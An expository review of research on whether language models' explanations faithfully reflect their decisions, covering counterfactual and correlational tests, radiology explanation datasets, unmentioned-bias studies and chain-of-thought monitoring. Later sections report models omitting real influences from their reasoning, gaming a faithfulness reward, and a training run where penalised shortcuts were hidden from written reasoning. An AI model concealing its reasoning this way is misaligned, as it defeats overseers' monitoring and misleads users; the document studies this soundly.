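The correlational test requires a model's probabilities, which companies do not always provide. In a 2025 study, Siegel and colleagues introduced a simpler version called phi-CCT, which measures the correlation between whether the inserted word changed the decision and whether the explanation mentions that word. In the first version of the study, phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in the full correlational score, and the original counterfactual test for only 6%.

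Both correlational scores have a weakness, which the revised study sets out: they depend on how many of the inserted words change the decision. For phi-CCT, the relationship is:

phi = (a − b) · √[p(1 − p) / m(1 − m)]

Here *a* is the share of decision-changing inserted words that the explanations mention, *b* is the share of other inserted words that they mention, *p* is the share of all inserted words that change the decision, and *m* is the share of all inserted words that the explanations mention.

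Suppose that 50 of 1,000 inserted words change a model's decision. A wordy explainer mentions 40 of those 50, but also 190 of the other 950. Its score is (0.80 − 0.20) · √[(0.05 · 0.95) / (0.23 · 0.77)], or 0.31. A terse explainer mentions 20 of the 50 and only 19 of the 950, and scores 0.43. Now suppose that 500 of the words change the decision and both explainers keep the same habits:

| Explainer | Mentions of words that change the decision | Mentions of other words | Score if 50 words change it | Score if 500 words change it |
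|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordy | 80% | 20% | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Terse | 40% | 2% | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The ranking flips, although neither explainer has become more or less faithful. When influential words are rare, most of the wordy explainer's mentions are false alarms. Only 40 of its 230 mentions were of words that mattered, compared with 20 of 39 for the terse one. This problem arises in practice. On ComVE, just 1.4% of insertions changed the decision of Qwen 2.5 72B, a large open model, and it scored better when asked for concise explanations.

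Siegel and colleagues devised another measure, F-AUROC, to avoid this. They ask a model for explanations of lengths from "very concise" to "very comprehensive" and plot the two mention rates for each length as a point. F-AUROC is the area under the outermost line through these points. It is 0.5 if the mentions carry no information and 1 if they are perfect. If the two explainers above were one model following two length instructions, its score would be 0.83 whether 50 or 500 words changed the decision.

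The 75-model study used 20,000 insertions per dataset. Within each model family, larger models scored higher on faithfulness, and scores on every measure rose with task accuracy. Instruction tuning made it possible to control how much an explanation mentions, but did not clearly improve the trade-off between mentioning influential words and leaving out the rest.

This is good evidence that scale helps on these tasks, but they all test common sense and give a model no incentive to conceal its reasoning. The most convincing reason is often also the best route to the right answer, so a capable model could score well just by giving plausible reasons. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest tasks on which a model can reach full accuracy only by using information it has been told to ignore. Camburu also worked on a 2026 study of biases that models fail to mention.

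The insertions are also limited to single adjectives and adverbs. If an input already contains a sufficient reason for the answer, adding a second one may barely shift the probabilities, even if the model relies on both. Checking whether the explanation mentions the inserted word can also mislead, since an explanation that calls the word irrelevant still counts as mentioning it.

Siegel and colleagues warned that a model trained to raise such a score might do so without becoming more faithful. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried such training on two models of about 8 billion parameters in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, with Siegel and Camburu as joint advisers. They rewarded each model for mentioning an insertion that had changed its decision and for omitting one that had not. When the insertions were hints such as "My teacher believes the answer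 is A", phi-CCT rose from near zero to 0.664 for one model and 0.607 for the other.

The researchers found no sign that the models were copying more of the prompt, but learning to disclose one kind of insertion mostly did not help them disclose the other. Before training, the researchers had recorded which insertions were influential. The models' decisions may have shifted during training to match those records, which would raise the score without better disclosure.

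### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that all of these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they only compare a model's outputs with one another. Self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since a model might produce its answers and explanations through separate internal processes that happen to agree. In their view, judging faithfulness requires looking inside the model.

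To support this, they ran eight existing tests on 11 language models, with 100 examples from each of five tasks. The results varied widely. On e-SNLI, between 1% and 65% of Llama 2 7B's explanations passed, depending on the test. This is a good reason not to treat any one pass rate as a measure of a model's overall faithfulness. But the tests could disagree even if each measured a real aspect of faithfulness, because some check whether an explanation mentions an influence on the answer, and others check whether the answer depends on the written reasoning.

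Parcalabescu and Frank also found no trend with model size, whereas the later 75-model study did. They could not rule out a trend, and they compared far fewer models on far fewer examples than the later study.

In an appendix to the 2024 paper, Siegel and colleagues reply that if inserting a word changes a model's probabilities, then the model's actual reasoning depends on that word in that context, and researchers can check whether the explanation reflects this. They add that looking inside a model doesn't guarantee a correct account of its reasoning either, citing a method for detecting what models "know" from their internal activity that was later found to pick up unrelated features. They suggest that a robust assessment may need both kinds of test.

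The reply is partly convincing, because an explanation that omits an influential word leaves out a real cause of the decision, whatever happened inside the model. But an explanation can pass the test just by mentioning that word. The model that mentioned the joyous horses may not have reasoned that joyous horses are not scrawny, and an illogical sentence containing "joyous" would also have passed. The counterfactual tests are therefore better at exposing unfaithful explanations than at confirming faithful ones.

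### Who else uses the tests

Parcalabescu and Frank, at Heidelberg University, criticize the counterfactual test but are also among its most thorough outside users. They ran it on all 11 models and ran the input reconstruction test on ComVE. They also proposed an alternative, CC-SHAP, which estimates how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. They concede that CC-SHAP also measures self-consistency. Of the existing tests, the counterfactual test produced results that matched CC-SHAP's most often.

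The 2025 study by Siegel and colleagues cites other work that builds on the counterfactual test. Wei Jie Yeo and colleagues used the test in 2024 and found that, within a single model family, instruction-tuned models were more faithful than base models. Danielle Villa and colleagues used it in 2025, as did Shuzhou Yuan and colleagues, though the Yuan study is not independent adoption because Atanasova was a co-author.

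Researchers have also adapted the tests to images. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removes one object from a picture and checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. Across eight models, explanations given after the answer tracked the removed object's influence better than reasoning written before the answer. The original counterfactual score could not count a removal as a failure if the answer stayed the same, so it was often close to perfect and of little use. This work comes from universities where Camburu and her regular co-authors are based, so it is weak evidence of wider adoption. The paper describes an earlier image version by Ding and colleagues (2025), which used 120 selected examples.

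Some outside researchers have adopted the critics' terms instead. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, call what they measure self-consistency and agree that faithfulness requires internal analysis. They examined a related test, in which researchers alter a model's chain of thought and expect its answer to change. More than half of the alterations in the existing datasets they checked were too weak to justify that expectation. This is less of a problem for the counterfactual test, which counts only insertions that changed the answer, and for its correlational version, which needs weak insertions for comparison. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), a study of models compressed to use less memory, applies CC-SHAP and includes e-SNLI among its datasets.

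## What have her students and co-authors added, and what grew up independently?

Camburu was one of three co-supervisors of Maxime Kayser's doctorate at Oxford, alongside the primary supervisor, Thomas Lukasiewicz, according to the acknowledgements of Kayser's thesis, *Language as Interface to Medical Image Representation Learning* (2025). Kayser also says there that Camburu kept shaping the research after she left Oxford.

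Her other main collaborators are better described as co-authors than as students. Noah Siegel, first author on the correlational tests, works at Google DeepMind and is also affiliated with University College London, where Camburu held her fellowship. Pepa Atanasova, first author on the counterfactual test, is an assistant professor at the University of Copenhagen, according to the slides for *When Explanations Lie*. Camburu also initiated a 2026 study of biases that models do not mention, which Iván Arcuschin of Poseidon Research and David Chanin of University College London led.

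### From captions to photographs

Kayser's first paper with Camburu, *e-ViL* (2021), extended Camburu's work to tasks that combine text and images. It compares four models on three datasets. *Harnessing the Power of Multi-Task Pretraining for Ground-Truth Level Natural Language Explanations* (2022) describes how the benchmark scores models on both the accuracy of their answers and people's ratings of their explanations.

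Kayser and colleagues built e-SNLI-VE, the largest of the three datasets, by adding the e-SNLI explanations to an existing dataset that had replaced SNLI's captions with the original photographs. This gave them over 430,000 examples. However, a photograph can settle something that its caption leaves open, so some "neutral" labels were no longer right. The researchers looked for these cases using other captions of the same photograph.

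The best model was their own, e-UG, which combines a network for images and text with GPT-2. Raters compared its explanations with human-written ones without knowing which was which, and judged e-UG's at least as good in 67.9% to 74.9% of cases, depending on the dataset. These figures count ties in the model's favour, and when Kayser analysed the individual ratings, all four models scored significantly below the human explanations.

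Kayser counted 108 citations of the paper by March 2025 and listed researchers who had reused its data, model or rating method. Not all of this reuse was independent, since Camburu co-authored one of the most frequently listed papers, by Majumder and colleagues.

### Explanations that radiologists had already written

Paying radiologists to explain thousands of X-rays would be very expensive. For *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language* (2022), Kayser, Camburu and their co-authors instead extracted explanations from 227,827 reports that radiologists had written in their ordinary work.

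To build the MIMIC-NLE dataset, the researchers searched radiology reports for phrases such as "compatible with" and "worrisome for", and discarded sentences about follow-up scans or the patient's position. A labelling program identified the findings in each remaining sentence. The researchers then applied rules, drawn up with a radiologist's help, to decide which finding was the diagnosis and which was the evidence. In "Confluent consolidation within the right upper lung worrisome for pneumonia", pneumonia is the diagnosis and consolidation, an area where something other than air fills the lung, is the evidence. The dataset has 38,003 pairs of images and explanations.

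This avoids one objection to e-SNLI, because the radiologists were explaining their own judgements, not labels someone else had chosen. But label leakage remains, since a sentence like the one above names the diagnosis. Radiologists also rely on information the image does not show, such as medical history, and a model that imitates them may learn to make it up. Kayser removed explanations that use such information from a second version, which has over 52,000.

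*WeNLEX* (2026), which uses the original dataset, describes it as the only known dataset with natural language explanations for chest X-ray classification. The paper also notes that about 15% of the explanations have no evidence label. Some give no evidence, while others give evidence that the labelling program doesn't cover.

In later experiments for the thesis, Kayser trained models to write out their reasoning about an X-ray before giving a diagnosis, and found signs that this improved accuracy on outside datasets. Kayser's most recent project there, which Camburu did not co-author, uses radiology reports to train models on brain scans. Its aim is better image analysis, not explanation.

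### When explanations misled clinicians

In their 2021 tutorial, Camburu and Akata argued that a plausible explanation can help a person make a decision, whatever its origin. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), which Camburu co-wrote, tested whether explanations give people this kind of practical help. It won an Outstanding Paper Award at EMNLP, a major conference on natural language processing.

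The participants were 85 doctors and medical students trained to read chest X-rays but not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". The suggestions came with no explanation, a text explanation, a saliency map, or both, with 20 cases in each condition. Participants were told that each condition used a different AI model, but the same image classifier made all the suggestions. The text explanations came from a predict-then-explain model trained on MIMIC-NLE.

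The researchers chose the cases so that 70% of the suggestions were correct. Three radiologists also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct clinical information it contained. A wrong suggestion could therefore come with a largely correct explanation, or the reverse.

Averaged over all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly. The differences appeared when the researchers separated the cases by the correctness of the advice and the explanation:

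| Cases | Comparison | Difference in participants' accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Text alone vs saliency map alone | −6.2 |
| Wrong advice | Text alone vs both | −7.3 |
| Correct advice, poorer explanation | Text alone vs saliency map alone | +6.6 |
| Correct advice, poorer explanation | Text alone vs both | +5.7 |
| Explanation quality matches the advice | Both vs no explanation | +6.3 |
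| Explanation quality matches the advice | Both vs text alone | +7.1 |

Text explanations made people more inclined to agree with the AI, which helped when the AI was right but hurt when it was wrong. Participants agreed with 67.3% of suggestions that came with text explanations alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. The harm was greatest when the advice was wrong but the explanation was relatively good. Participants were then 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they had no text explanation. In one such case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, with an explanation that the radiologists had rated highly.

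Participants nevertheless liked the text explanations best. They ranked saliency maps last, below no explanation at all, and thought the model with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

Combining text with a saliency map looks promising, but the evidence is limited. The gains in the last two rows of the table occur only when good explanations accompany correct advice and poor ones accompany wrong advice, which a doctor cannot know in advance. The study also took place online, and an AI system in a hospital would probably be right more than 70% of the time.

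This is still good evidence against relying on plausibility, because a convincing text led some participants to accept wrong advice even though they could see the X-ray. But the study didn't measure faithfulness, so it cannot show whether more faithful explanations would have prevented this.

### Biases that the reasoning leaves out

The counterfactual test requires someone to choose what to insert. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated that choice and applied the idea to hiring, loans and university admissions. Camburu started the project, oversaw it and contributed to the experimental design, while Arcuschin and Chanin led the design of the method and ran the experiments. Adrià Garriga-Alonso provided the statistical expertise.

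The method looks for factors that change a model's decisions but that its chain of thought rarely cites:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes factors that might influence a decision, such as religion or a formal writing style.
2. Another model writes two versions of each application that differ only in that factor. A third checks the versions and rejects factors that bring in other differences. This check removed 42% of the proposed factors.
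3. The model under test decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning. A statistical test then checks whether the changes in its decisions favour one version more than chance would explain. The threshold becomes stricter as the number of factors tested increases.
4. A judge model reads the reasoning wherever the decision changed. If more than 30% of these cases cite the factor, the researchers do not count it as an unmentioned bias.

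In the loan task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from majority religions. It mentioned religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

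The size of the effect and its p-value imply that the decision changed in roughly 350 of the 2,500 pairs, about 220 times in favour of the minority religion and 130 times against it. The model's answers vary somewhat from run to run, so many of these changes may have had nothing to do with religion, and reasoning that didn't mention it would then be accurate. But the net effect is about 90 decisions, and the 12.4% of changed decisions whose reasoning mentioned religion come to only about 43. Even if religion had changed all 43, about half of the net effect would remain unexplained.

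Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on each task. The table shows how many of them had at least one unmentioned bias of each kind:

| Task | Applications | Gender | Race or ethnicity | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 | 5 | Spanish ability (1) |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 | 2 | English proficiency (3), formal tone (2), religion (1) |
| University admissions | 1,500 | 3 | 4 | None |

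All the gender biases favoured women, and all the racial and ethnic ones favoured minorities. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had already found the gender and race biases in the hiring data by hand, so the new contributions are the automated search and the less obvious factors it found. The researchers use "bias" for any systematic effect on decisions, whether or not it is unfair.

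The results depend heavily on other language models, which propose the factors, write the versions and judge the reasoning. On 100 examples, the judge agreed with two of the researchers 84% of the time, and most of its mistakes were counting a factor as cited when the researchers thought it was not. The method found 34 of 40 biases that the researchers had secretly planted in a model. Given these checks, missed biases are a bigger concern than false alarms.

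The rule for citing a factor is also generous. A model that calls an applicant's heritage irrelevant counts as citing it, even if heritage then affects the decision. This may partly explain why xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which often comments on applicants' backgrounds, had few unmentioned biases.

An OpenAI grant for research on controlling very capable AI systems supported Camburu's part in the study. OpenAI also made one of the seven models tested and all the language models used to propose factors, write versions and judge reasoning.

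### A more favourable measure

Siegel has since worked on faithfulness with other collaborators. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which he wrote with Harry Mayne, Justin Singh Kang and others, criticises the random word insertions used in his earlier work with Camburu because they often produce irrelevant or unnatural inputs. It instead uses pairs of similar real cases, such as two patients who differ in age.

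An observer model sees a model's answer to one case and predicts its answer to the other, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 80% to 85%, the score is 0.25. Across 18 recent models, explanations removed 11% to 37% of the observer's errors. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

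Other results are less favourable. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In a choice between two groups of pedestrians, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. Faithfulness scores rose with model size in two families of open models but showed no clear trend among commercial ones, which limits how far the trend in Siegel and Camburu's 75-model study can be extended.

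### What others developed

The idea of faithfulness developed outside Camburu's group. In 2020, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg set out the now standard distinction between faithful and plausible explanations. Siegel and colleagues note that the pair traced this use of "faithful" back to 1985. Kayser, Camburu and their co-authors use Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions in the X-ray study.

Research on whether a chain of thought is faithful also has other origins. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues rearranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". Models then tended to choose "(A)" for new questions and gave reasons that did not mention the pattern. The method is close in logic to the counterfactual test that Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues published the same year, but Turpin and colleagues used prompted language models, which did not need to be trained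 on human-written explanations.

Also in 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues changed the reasoning instead of the question. They cut a chain of thought short or added mistakes to it, then checked whether the answer changed. This tests whether the answer depends on the reasoning, which the counterfactual test does not measure. Samuel Bowman, who led the work on the original SNLI dataset, co-wrote both 2023 studies, which gives them one indirect link to e-SNLI.

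AI companies have their own reason to study the question, because they want to monitor models by reading their reasoning. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* quotes Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which said that the company had no viable dedicated tests of faithful reasoning. In October 2026 Google described a training run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* in which it had accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This matters for any attempt to improve explanations through training, including the one that Siegel and Camburu advised, because a model can learn to change its explanations without changing its behavior.

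Other researchers build on her group's work. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites the correlational counterfactual test among existing methods. Tests like it show how often a model's explanations are unfaithful overall, whereas *FaithCoT-Bench* addresses whether a user should trust a particular explanation.

Shen and colleagues had two experts label over 1,000 chains of thought from four models. The experts judged more than 300 unfaithful, including 185 that came with correct answers. They could not see how the models had reached their answers, so they had to rely on signs in the text, most often a skipped step. People skip steps in honest explanations too, so these labels are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than experiments in which researchers change the input and observe the result.
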